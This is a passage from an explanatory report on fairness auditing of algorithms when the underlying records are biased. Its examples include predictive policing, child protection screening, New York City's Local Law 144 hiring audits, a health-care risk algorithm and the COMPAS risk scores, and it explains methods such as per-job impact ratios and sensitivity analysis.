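A separate reporting rate for each square would help, but no ordinary survey could measure it. The map has about 880 squares, so a survey of 10,000 people would reach about 11 residents in each, of whom one or two would be recent victims. Even the district rates are uncertain. If the survey behind them interviewed equal numbers in each district, it found about 95 victims in Usaquén, and the 95% interval around the reporting rate of 13% runs from about 6% to 20%. Surveys also usually ask where people live, not where the crime happened, so someone robbed downtown counts toward the reporting rate for the area where they live.

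Changing the algorithm doesn't solve the problem either. Akpinar and colleagues repeated the exercise with a moving average, which forecasts crime in each square from its own past counts and gives recent days more weight. The results were similar, because both methods are essentially weighted averages of earlier reports. This finding also matters for police departments that don't buy forecasting software. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (Moews, 2025) cites an estimate that 90.8% of US police departments use hot-spot policing.

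Wu and Frias-Martinez built a correction into the model. It estimates reporting rates from census figures such as poverty and unemployment, and adjusts the forecasts during training. In tests on Austin, Baltimore, Chicago and Minneapolis, the forecasts became fairer but less accurate. Some of the loss in accuracy may not be real, because the study's crime data came from police records, so a correct forecast of an unreported crime would look like an error. The correction also assumes that census figures reliably predict who reports crime, and the evidence for that is mixed.

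### Who reports crime?

A study by Xie and Lauritsen, included in Akpinar and colleagues' review of the research, found that victims reported 44% of assaults in which both the victim and the offender were Black, compared with 25–33% for other racial combinations. For assaults, this is the opposite of the common assumption that Black Americans are the least likely to call the police. The evidence on poverty is inconsistent. One American study found that people in disadvantaged neighborhoods were less likely to report simple assaults, but found no such difference for robberies or aggravated assaults.

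The bias in Bogotá doesn't simply follow class either. Usaquén is one of the city's wealthiest districts, but its reporting rate was low. Akpinar and colleagues suggest this may be because an unusually large share of its crimes are burglaries and thefts, which victims may consider less serious. Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums, also had a below-average reporting rate, at 17%. The districts that received too many hot spots ranged from middle class to poor.

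Other differences are more consistent. Women and older people are more likely to report crimes against them, as are victims who were injured or saw a weapon.

Police behavior can also affect how many crimes people report. After news broke in Milwaukee that police had beaten an unarmed Black man, residents reported far fewer crimes, particularly in Black neighborhoods. Another study found that people whom officers had approached were less likely to report later crimes, and that the effect was stronger for Black and poorer people. Heavy or abusive policing can therefore reduce victims' reports, which seriously weakens the claim that these reports are free of police bias.

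The resulting errors can leave people with too little policing as well as too much. Suppose two neighborhoods each have 100 assaults, and victims report 44 in one and 30 in the other. If police divide patrols in proportion to reports, the first neighborhood gets 59% of the patrols. Its residents will probably face more stops, but they will also get more protection. Jabri's results for marked boxes suggest that this protection can be substantial. An auditor who looks only for excessive policing of minorities would miss a neighborhood that police neglect because its residents have stopped calling.

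### Estimating reporting from duplicate reports

Cities can sometimes estimate reporting rates without a survey. New Yorkers call 311, the city's non-emergency line, about problems such as fallen trees, and several people often report the same tree. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses these duplicates to estimate how quickly people report problems.

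The first report establishes that a problem exists. The researchers then count any further reports until an inspector arrives or a fixed period ends:

reporting rate = number of further reports ÷ total days of observation

They leave out the first report because every problem in the database has one, including problems in places where people rarely call.

Suppose neighborhoods A and B each have ten fallen trees, and inspectors reach each tree ten days after it is first reported. That gives 100 days of observation per neighborhood. If residents make 20 further reports in A and 5 in B during those days, the rates are 0.2 and 0.05 reports per day. If people report independently and at a steady rate, the average wait for a first report is one divided by the rate, or 5 days in A and 20 days in B. The chance that a problem lasting T days is never reported is e^(−rate × T). For a 20-day problem,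 this is about 2% in A and 37% in B.

The number of reports must be divided by time, because a longer wait for an inspection leaves more time for duplicates. Manhattan had fewer reports per tree problem than Queens (1.12 compared with 1.31), but its median wait was also much shorter (2.3 days compared with 5.5). After adjusting for this and for the type of problem, Liu and colleagues estimated that people take an average of 2.2 days to report a typical hazardous tree in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Some neighborhoods reported similar problems three times as quickly as others. Reporting was faster in denser, richer and whiter areas, and in those with more college graduates. In Chicago, density and the Black share of the population had the same relationship with reporting as in New York, but some other characteristics did not.

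The researchers checked their estimates using Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York on August 4, 2020, because they knew roughly when the trees had fallen. When they grouped the trees by predicted delay, the predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the average actual delays. For individual trees, the correlation was only 0.20. The method is therefore useful for comparing kinds of places and problems but poor at predicting the delay for a particular tree.

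The city could use the estimates to inspect more often in places where people report slowly. But the method requires several people to independently notice the same problem, and the agency must record which reports are duplicates. Liu and colleagues say it could work for emergencies with several independent witnesses, but not easily for private problems such as bedbugs in an apartment. Burglaries are usually private too, so the method is unlikely to correct the burglary forecasts that vendors defend as unbiased.

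### Calls about children

Child protection agencies also rely on reports. In Michigan, teachers, doctors, police officers and members of the public call a hotline when they suspect abuse or neglect. A screener decides whether to open an investigation, and an investigator then decides whether to recommend foster care.

In *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023) studied more than 200,000 allegations of child maltreatment in Michigan and found that calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children at the same risk of later maltreatment at home. Michigan assigns calls and cases to staff by rotation, so strict and lenient staff see similar families. The outcomes of children whom lenient staff leave at home therefore help researchers estimate the risk for all the children, just as the outcomes of defendants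 released by lenient judges do in bail studies.

A follow-up paper, *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024), calculates how an algorithm could remove this disparity. Investigators would have to lower the risk threshold for placing white children in foster care by about 4%. Black and white children with the same risk would then be equally likely to enter care once an investigation had begun, and an auditor who examined only investigated cases would find no disparity. But screeners had already opened investigations for Black children 8% more often than for white children with the same risk. To remove the disparity among all calls, the threshold for white children would have to fall by another 2%.

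Both changes would place more white children in care. This may be appropriate, because the disparity was concentrated among children who would have faced further maltreatment at home. The researchers suggest that Black children's higher placement rate may protect them, which would mean the system is failing some white children.

The study can't correct for bias in who gets reported to the hotline, because nobody has a list of the children who could have been reported but weren't. It measures later maltreatment by whether a new investigation begins within six months, and those investigations also usually start with another report. If people report Black families more readily for the same conduct, Black children's measured risk will be too high, and the study will probably understate the disparity.

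Drake, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Racial/Ethnic Differences in Child Protective Services Reporting, Substantiation and Placement*, used national data to compare the gap between Black and white children in reports with the gaps in child poverty, infant mortality and other measures that don't depend on the hotline. The gap in reports was smaller, so they concluded there was no evidence that Black children were over-reported. This is useful evidence against the common assumption of over-reporting, but it depends on how closely maltreatment follows the other measures. If the gap in maltreatment is much smaller than the gap in poverty, people could still be over-reporting Black families.

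Drake and colleagues also found that, in recent years, Black children were less likely than white children to enter care after a report. The Michigan study's result may differ because it covered one state and compared children by their later risk, while Drake and colleagues adjusted for recorded details such as age, type of maltreatment and local income.

Some hotlines now use algorithms that draw on another source of uneven records. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* since 2016 to help screeners decide how to respond to a call. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks has criticized it for relying on data about families who use public services. A parent's mental health treatment may appear in government records if a public program paid for it, but not if a private insurer did. The database may then show zero treatments for the privately insured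 parent, as it would for someone who never needed any. Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, found that such gaps can in theory widen or narrow disparities in whom a model selects, but usually widened them in tests with real data.

A screening tool may still improve on unaided staff. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a child protection algorithm, found that giving workers access to the tool reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children and may have eliminated them, though the estimates were imprecise. But the experiment used the algorithm's own score to identify low-risk children. If the score overstated the risk for some Black children enough to class them as high-risk, the measured disparity would have left out needless investigations of their families.

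## How can a hiring tool pass a legally required bias audit and still discriminate?

Most of the audits described so far were voluntary, but New York City requires them by law. Under Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may not use certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked its outputs for bias within the past year. The audit consists mainly of impact ratios, and these can look good even if the software treats applicants for a particular job very unequally.

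### What Local Law 144 requires

According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank, classify or recommend candidates. The law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who gives a software score and an interview equal weight therefore needs no audit. Software that searches résumé banks or invites people to apply is also exempt, because the law protects only people who have applied for a specific job.

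The auditor calculates impact ratios, relative to the most selected group, for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, such as Asian women. The law doesn't require comparisons by age or disability.

If the software scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. That share can differ greatly from the share that gets an interview. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply, and 500 in each group score above the median. The audit's impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 150 of them are from group A, then 15% of group A and 5% of group B get interviews, a ratio of 0.33.

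The data must normally come from real use of the software, but auditors may combine records from several employers. If there are too few records, they may use "test data" from another source, and the city sets no standards for this data. They may omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must justify this and report the group's size and rate. The employer must then post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown.

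New York City's Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers, says the law doesn't require any specific action based on the results. In one sample audit in the city's rules, software that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.58 for white applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. An employer with these results could post them and keep using the software without breaking Local Law 144, though other laws against discrimination would still apply. When people say a tool "passed", they usually mean its ratios satisfied the four-fifths rule.

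### Compliance and enforcement

The city has no public list of these audits. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits, posted by 31 organizations up to early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use applicant-tracking software.

Not all of that software falls under the law, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. So when an employer posts nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it has broken the law or has no software that needs an audit. *Null Compliance* (2024), an earlier study of the law, calls this "null compliance."

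In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller concluded that New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its bias audit law, was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city had trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The city agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, published on the blog of a firm that sells bias audits.

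The department has since become more aggressive in general, with a new commissioner and more money and staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that the city also plans wider regulation of AI's effects on workers. Stricter enforcement of Local Law 144 would produce more audits but wouldn't change what they measure.

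### How pooling hides disparities

An auditor who combines records from different jobs can miss a disparity in every one of them. Suppose an employer uses the same vendor's software to recommend applicants for warehouse and finance jobs:

| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 150 of 500 (30%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.50 |
| Finance jobs | 300 of 500 (60%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 0.50 |
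| Both together | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 1.00 |

The software recommends group B for finance jobs at half the rate of group A, and does the reverse for warehouse jobs. The two gaps cancel when the figures are pooled, so the audit reports perfect equality.

Pooling can even hide a disadvantage that affects the same group in both jobs. Suppose the software recommends 80% of group A and 60% of group B for the warehouse, and 40% of group A and 30% of group B for finance. The impact ratio is 0.75 in each job. But if 800 of group B's 1,000 applicants and only 200 of group A's 1,000 apply to the warehouse, and the rest apply to finance, the software recommends 54% of group B overall and 48% of group A. The pooled figures make group A look disadvantaged, although the ratio of 0.89 would still pass. Pooling had a different effect in the Berkeley admissions case, where it created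 an apparent disadvantage for women that was absent from most departments.

New York's rules allow this kind of pooling, and the city's guide confirms that the employers who supply the data can be hiring for different types of positions. An employer may therefore post an audit that contains very little of its own hiring data. Gerchick and colleagues found that audits of HireVue software posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably included results from the same underlying analyses. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

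### Four million applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) measured how much was hidden by pooling in the records of one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model then recommends applicants who play like those employees.

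The label in this training data is whether someone already works in the job, so it reflects whom the employer hired in the past. The vendor tried to remove bias from each model before clients used it. Its own researchers had analyzed about 400,000 candidates and reported a Black–white impact ratio of 0.93 (Webster, 2025, *Fairness Is Not Enough*). This pooled analysis was not an audit under Local Law 144, but it had the same weakness.

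The Stanford-led team obtained about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people submitted to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics couldn't edit or veto the research. Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio among these groups was 0.90, well above the 0.8 minimum under the four-fifths rule.

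They then examined each position separately. They counted adverse impact only where a group's ratio was below 0.80 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 (10.6%) had adverse impact against them. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the corresponding figures were 5.3% of positions and 15% of applications. If the models had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most favored group in those positions, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

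The problem also varied by role:

| Type of job | Positions examined | Impact ratio for Black applicants across these jobs | Positions with adverse impact against Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 48 | 0.81 | 17% |
| Management | 34 | 0.87 | 15% |
| Business and finance | 115 | 0.83 | 14% |
| Office and administrative | 41 | 0.83 | 7% |
| Sales | 64 | 0.94 | 3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 8 | 0.65 | 25% |

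Only architecture and engineering, with eight positions, had an overall ratio low enough to raise concern. In the other rows, even an auditor who grouped similar jobs would have missed the affected positions. The table is incomplete because more than half of the 772 positions had no occupation code.

In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana describes a model that favors a group for warehouse jobs and disfavors it for finance jobs, and says this is "roughly the pattern we found". But the published figures suggest that large gaps were mostly diluted by averaging them with many smaller ones, rather than canceled by gaps in the opposite direction. Only about 4 of 877 positions had adverse impact against white applicants, so there were few large opposite gaps.

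Impact ratios also don't show whether the same people are rejected repeatedly. Some employers shared a model, and applicants' game results stayed on file for 330 days. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendations, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. The researchers estimated that applicants would need to apply to 25 positions to reduce the risk of getting no recommendations below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

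The study covers one vendor with an unusual method, and about 60% of applicants didn't report their race. The researchers didn't know how employers used the recommendations or how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. The results therefore establish adverse impact in particular jobs, but they don't show that the models treated equally qualified people differently.

### Equal rates and equal qualifications

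Impact ratios can't settle that question either, because they don't account for qualifications. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 40 in each group are qualified. The software correctly identifies the 40 qualified applicants in group A and selects them all. It can't interpret group B's qualifications, perhaps because many of them come from foreign schools, so it picks 40 people from that group at random, of whom about 16 will be qualified.

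The impact ratio is 1.00, but a qualified applicant from group A is certain to be selected, while one from group B has a 40% chance. If the employer hires everyone selected, its performance records will also make group B look less capable. The employer can't correct this impression from those records, because it never learns how the qualified people it rejected would have performed.

Software that picks applicants at random would have an impact ratio close to 1. Webster tested eight AI platforms on fictitious résumés and found that several that seemed relatively unbiased couldn't tell relevant experience from irrelevant. Gerchick and colleagues found that some New York audits used a random number generator to invent applicants' scores. Such scores will usually produce similar rates for every group, however the real software behaves.

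Unequal rates may also reflect a real difference in qualifications, so an auditor needs information about qualifications to recognize discrimination in either case.

### The illusion of fairness

Researchers can get this information from a field experiment in which they send employers applications from fictitious, equally qualified people. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues used an earlier experiment on age discrimination, in which researchers sent about 40,000 résumés to more than 13,000 openings for retail sales, administrative, cleaning and security jobs in 11 US cities. Applicants for the same job had comparable skills and experience but differed in age. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65.

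Sariola and colleagues trained classifiers to imitate the employers' decisions. They also tried a common remedy for biased data, randomly deleting rejected older applicants from the training set until both age groups had the same callback rate. They measured fairness by the gap in false positive rates between the age groups. A false positive is an applicant whom employers had rejected but the classifier selects for a callback. If the rate is higher for younger applicants, the classifier favors them.

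Without the remedy, a random forest classifier had a false positive rate 3.8 percentage points higher for younger applicants. After the remedy, the rate was 3.1 points higher for older applicants, so the classifier no longer appeared to favor the young.

But the test still treated the employers' biased decisions as correct. The researchers therefore used a model to estimate how much each applicant's age had affected the chance of a callback. They changed some younger applicants' callbacks to rejections and some older applicants' rejections to callbacks until both groups had the same callback rate, as equally qualified groups should. Measured against these corrected labels, the random forest still favored younger applicants by 4.2 points after the remedy, and a neural network favored them by 9.5 points.

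They give an invented example of how correcting labels can reveal a larger gap:

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected by employers | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, selected by the classifier | 30 (30%) | 20 (20%) |
| Rejected after correction | 120 | 80 |
| Of these, selected by the classifier | 45 (37.5%) | 5 (6.3%) |

Among younger applicants, 20 had been called back because of their age, and the classifier selected 15 of them. The original test counted those 15 as correct choices, but they become false positives after the correction. Among older applicants, 20 had been rejected because of their age, and the classifier selected 15 of them too. The original test counted those 15 as mistakes, but they were good choices. The gap therefore grows from 10 points to 31.

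The size of the disparity in the real data is less certain than its existence. The researchers knew that the groups should have equal callback rates, but they had to estimate which individual decisions to change. Their published algorithm reverses rejections for the older applicants with the *smallest* estimated effect of age. Their stated aim would require the largest, so this may be a misprint. The classifiers also predicted callbacks only slightly better than guessing. The researchers measured false positives instead of impact ratios, so their results don't show what a New York audit would have found, and such an audit wouldn't have to examine age at all.

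Also correcting the training data reduced the random forest's gap to 1.7 points and slightly lowered its accuracy. Most employers couldn't do this with their own records, because their applicants' qualifications differ and nobody knows what the callback rates should be. Sariola and colleagues simulated one such difference by making younger applicants much more likely to speak Spanish, a skill that employers favored. In the most extreme case, the neural network appeared to favor older applicants by 11 points on the original labels but favored younger ones by 27 points on the corrected labels.

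### Applicants of unknown race

Many applicants don't state their race or sex. New York auditors must report how many there are but leave them out of the impact ratios. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants, and in several audits the people left out far outnumbered those counted.

To see how much this could matter, they calculated the range of selection rates that each group might have. If x applicants are of unknown race, the extreme possibilities are that all of them belong to the group and the software rejected them all, or that it selected them all:

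selected / (applied + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

In one of the city's sample audits, the software selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.84. It also assessed 250 people of unknown race or sex. If they were all Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. If, more realistically, Black people made up the same share of these 250 as of the other applicants, or about 38, the ratio could be from 0.77 to 0.94, so the audit still couldn't establish whether the software met the four-fifths rule.

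Across the published audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.80 under the extreme assumption and 28% under the more realistic one. These percentages don't estimate how often the software fails. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants was unknown.

The city doesn't allow auditors to fill the gaps by guessing race, as researchers did from names and addresses in the tax study. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, show why guesses can mislead. Suppose software selects 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75. If 30% of the people whom the auditor labels Black are really white, and 5% of those labeled white are really Black, the estimated rates are

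labeled Black: 0.70 × 45% + 0.30 × 60% = 49.5%

labeled white: 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 45% = 59.25%

The estimated ratio is 0.84, so a tool that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass.

Guesses about race can also exaggerate a gap. White people who live in mostly Black neighborhoods are more likely to be labeled Black, and they may differ from other white people in ways that affect the outcome. If the software selected only 30% of the mislabeled white applicants, the rate for people labeled Black would fall to 40.5%, and the estimated ratio would be no higher than 0.68. Xin and colleagues found evidence of both kinds of error when they compared guessed race with voters' self-reported race in North Carolina data on car insurance prices. The size of the errors may differ in hiring.

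Missing demographic data may matter less for some other decisions, such as choosing a method for making a model fairer. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, compared several such methods using US census survey data. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels changed which method the audit recommended in 37% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random sample changed the recommendation 54% of the time. Tomar hid the labels only while training and adjusting the models and used the complete labels to evaluate them, so this result doesn't show that an impact ratio based on incomplete data is reliable.

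Some people never enter the data. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited seven stages of hiring at Barcelona's public employment agency and found no candidates aged 55 or over, although people of that age make up 15.6% of the city's labor force. An audit comparing selection rates among the agency's candidates would have had no rate for that age group.

### The case for the audits

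Despite these problems, the New York audits show large disparities. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits reported at least one impact ratio below 0.80. All of these low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex. Some of the low ratios may be due to chance in small groups. But employers would probably have published few of these figures voluntarily, and researchers and job seekers can now ask about them.

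The calculations also take little work, and the city could improve them without adding much more by requiring a separate ratio for each job, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend.

Separate ratios would be unreliable for jobs with few applicants, which is a legitimate reason for pooling. By the sample-size formula used earlier for random checks, an auditor needs about 385 applicants per group to reliably distinguish a 40% selection rate from a 50% one (a ratio of 0.80). The positions in the Stanford-led study received about 2,400 applications on average, but many employers receive far fewer. Those employers could combine records from similar jobs, and auditors could publish separate figures for the larger jobs alongside the pooled ones.

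## What evidence can reveal what an output-based audit misses?

Separate impact ratios for each job would expose many of the disparities that pooling hides in New York's hiring audits. But an auditor can't find out whether records are wrong by regrouping them, and needs outside evidence such as random tax audits, comparisons with unpatrolled boxes, or surveys and duplicate reports from the public. Many agencies can't run a trial or a survey, but some of them have a better measure of the outcome in another database. Almost any auditor can calculate how wrong the records would have to be to change a conclusion.

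### A second measure of the outcome

Many US health systems offer patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programs are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose who gets a place. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to score patients. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

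Hospitals treated the score as a measure of need, but the developers had trained the algorithm to predict the next year's medical costs. If an auditor had checked the scores against those costs, the algorithm would have passed. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, and in the top 5% of scores they were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared selection rates might even have concluded that the algorithm favored Black patients, who made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, an impact ratio of about 1.6.

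The researchers also had the patients' health records, so they could compare the scores with how sick the patients were. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same scores.

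The two checks give different results because the hospital and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Suppose a Black patient has five chronic conditions and receives $2,000 of care for each, while a white patient has four and receives $2,500 for each. Each patient's care costs $10,000, so an algorithm that predicts costs perfectly gives them the same score. In the real data, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of conditions. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits but more emergency care and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers point to other obstacles, including transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of the health system and doctors' biases.

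To estimate the effect on who gets help, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a series of swaps. They replaced relatively healthy white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe this as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the researchers tested that change separately and found a smaller effect. They trained new algorithms on the hospital's data, each with a different label:

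| What the algorithm predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. It also lowered the group's share of the hospital's spending, which matters if the program is partly meant to save money. Ragnedda and Ruiu describe the algorithm as "competently predicting the wrong thing", though the developers' original choice of label was common in the industry and had a plausible rationale.

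Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. If they had picked the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores, it would have been 26.9%. This is a reason to be cautious when an agency says that human review makes up for a biased score.

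The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

A second measure is useful only if it doesn't share the errors of the first. A chronic condition counts only after a doctor diagnoses it, and Black patients made fewer outpatient visits. If doctors missed more of their illnesses, the true gap in health is larger than the one in the study. Laboratory results depend less on a doctor's judgment, though someone still has to order the test. The method also requires unusual access. The researchers had the algorithm's scores, its inputs, the insurance claims and the medical records, while most outside auditors get only the scores.

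### How wrong would the records have to be?

For many outcomes, including most crimes, no second database exists. An auditor can still use *sensitivity analysis* to work out how large a difference in detection would overturn a conclusion.

In the housing example, the recorded error rates are 6% for group A and 3% for group B, a ratio of 2. Dividing this by the ratio of detection rates gives the ratio of true error rates:

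| Detection rate of A divided by that of B | 0.5 | 1 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True error rate of A divided by that of B | 4 | 2 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.8 |

A detection ratio of 2 removes the whole difference between the groups, and a ratio of 1.6 is enough to bring it within the four-fifths range. The auditor can publish these figures without knowing the real detection ratio, and readers can then judge whether either ratio is plausible for this city.

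Hit rates and error rates need a further step because they depend on whether the system flagged the people whose errors nobody found. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, a 2020 paper by Riccardo Fogliato, Max G'Sell and Alexandra Chouldechova, derives the best and worst cases of these rates for court risk scores. The researchers call people who reoffend without being caught "hidden recidivists".

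Two assumptions keep the mathematics simple. The first is that every recorded reoffense really happened, which rules out false arrests. The second is that the records are complete for Black defendants, so the only unrecorded reoffenders are white. The second assumption is not meant literally. It lets one number represent how much more reoffending the police miss among white defendants than among Black defendants, and the paper shows how to do without it.

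Applied to the housing example, the same reasoning treats group A's records as complete and supposes that inspectors missed h errors in group B. The limits are then:

recorded hits / flags ≤ true hit rate ≤ (recorded hits + h) / flags

(false flags − h) / (claims without a recorded error − h) ≤ true false positive rate ≤ false flags / (claims without a recorded error − h)

"False flags" here means flagged claims without a recorded error. Each measure reaches one limit if the system flagged all the hidden errors and the other if it flagged none of them. Group B has 30 recorded errors, so 30 hidden ones would give it the same error rate as group A:

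| | Group A | Group B, from the records | Group B, with 30 hidden errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 22% | 22% | 22% to 82% |
| False positive rate | 16.6% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 4.1% |
| Share of errors the system misses | 27% | 63% | 32% to 82% |

Sensitivity analysis can strengthen some conclusions while weakening others. The finding of equal hit rates holds only if the system flagged none of the hidden errors. But the system wrongly flags group A more often, and misses more of group B's errors, regardless of where the hidden errors are.

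### Two court risk scores

The researchers applied their method to COMPAS, which its supporters had defended as calibrated. A standard test found no significant departure from calibration (p = 0.49). But it would have found one if just 20 white defendants with a score of 8 out of 10 had reoffended without being caught. Hidden reoffenders are unlikely to all have the same score, so the researchers also limited how many could be at any one score. Under that limit, calibration would have failed with 30 hidden reoffenders, spread over scores of 6, 7 and 8.

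They also examined the claim that COMPAS had unequal error rates only because Black defendants reoffended more often. If 12% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, the two groups would have the same reoffending rate. Yet for most ways of distributing the hidden reoffenders between high and low scores, the gaps in error rates grew. Many of them would probably have low scores, so the tool would have wrongly rated white reoffenders as safe even more often than the records suggest.

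The other case concerned data from Pennsylvania's sentencing commission, which had reported that its tool seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. The researchers couldn't obtain that tool, so they built a similar one and found the same pattern. But their tool could be calibrated for actual reoffending if 1,001 white reoffenders had escaped arrest, in addition to the 13,552 whom police had caught. That is 6.9% of all white reoffenders, or a detection ratio of only about 1.07. If police do miss that many more white reoffenders, lowering white offenders' scores to correct the apparent overestimate could introduce a bias.

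These figures describe only what is possible. The 1,001 hidden reoffenders would need to have particular scores, and the range of possible results soon becomes very wide. If 12% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, COMPAS's ability to rank white defendants by risk could be anywhere from almost useless to good. An auditor can narrow the range by making further assumptions, such as that police catch the same share of white reoffenders at every score, but if the assumption is wrong, the narrower range gives false confidence. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding others one at a time, so that readers can see which of them produce the result.

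Fawkes and colleagues extended the method to other kinds of error, including missing people, and tried it on 14 common fairness datasets. Every dataset had at least one serious problem with its labels, its selection of people, or other policies that affected the outcome. In one test on income data, wrong labels for 5% of people and another 5% of people missing were enough to make the worst-case disparity as large as mathematically possible.

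Equal selection rates were the most robust measure in their tests because they don't use the recorded outcome. However, they can't show whether a disparity is justified. Equal hit rates were among the least robust measures.

Sensitivity analysis is easy to run with the free software that Fawkes and colleagues provide. Its main weakness is that someone still has to decide how large a detection gap is plausible. *Differential Enforcement and the Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues, 2022) gives one indication, based on a survey in which people report their own offenses. It estimates that among men over 30 who commit drug offenses or drive drunk, police arrest Black men about 2.5 times as often as white men. If Black men in this age group had twice the recorded rate of those offenses, that would be weak evidence that they commit more of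 them.

### Measuring detection directly

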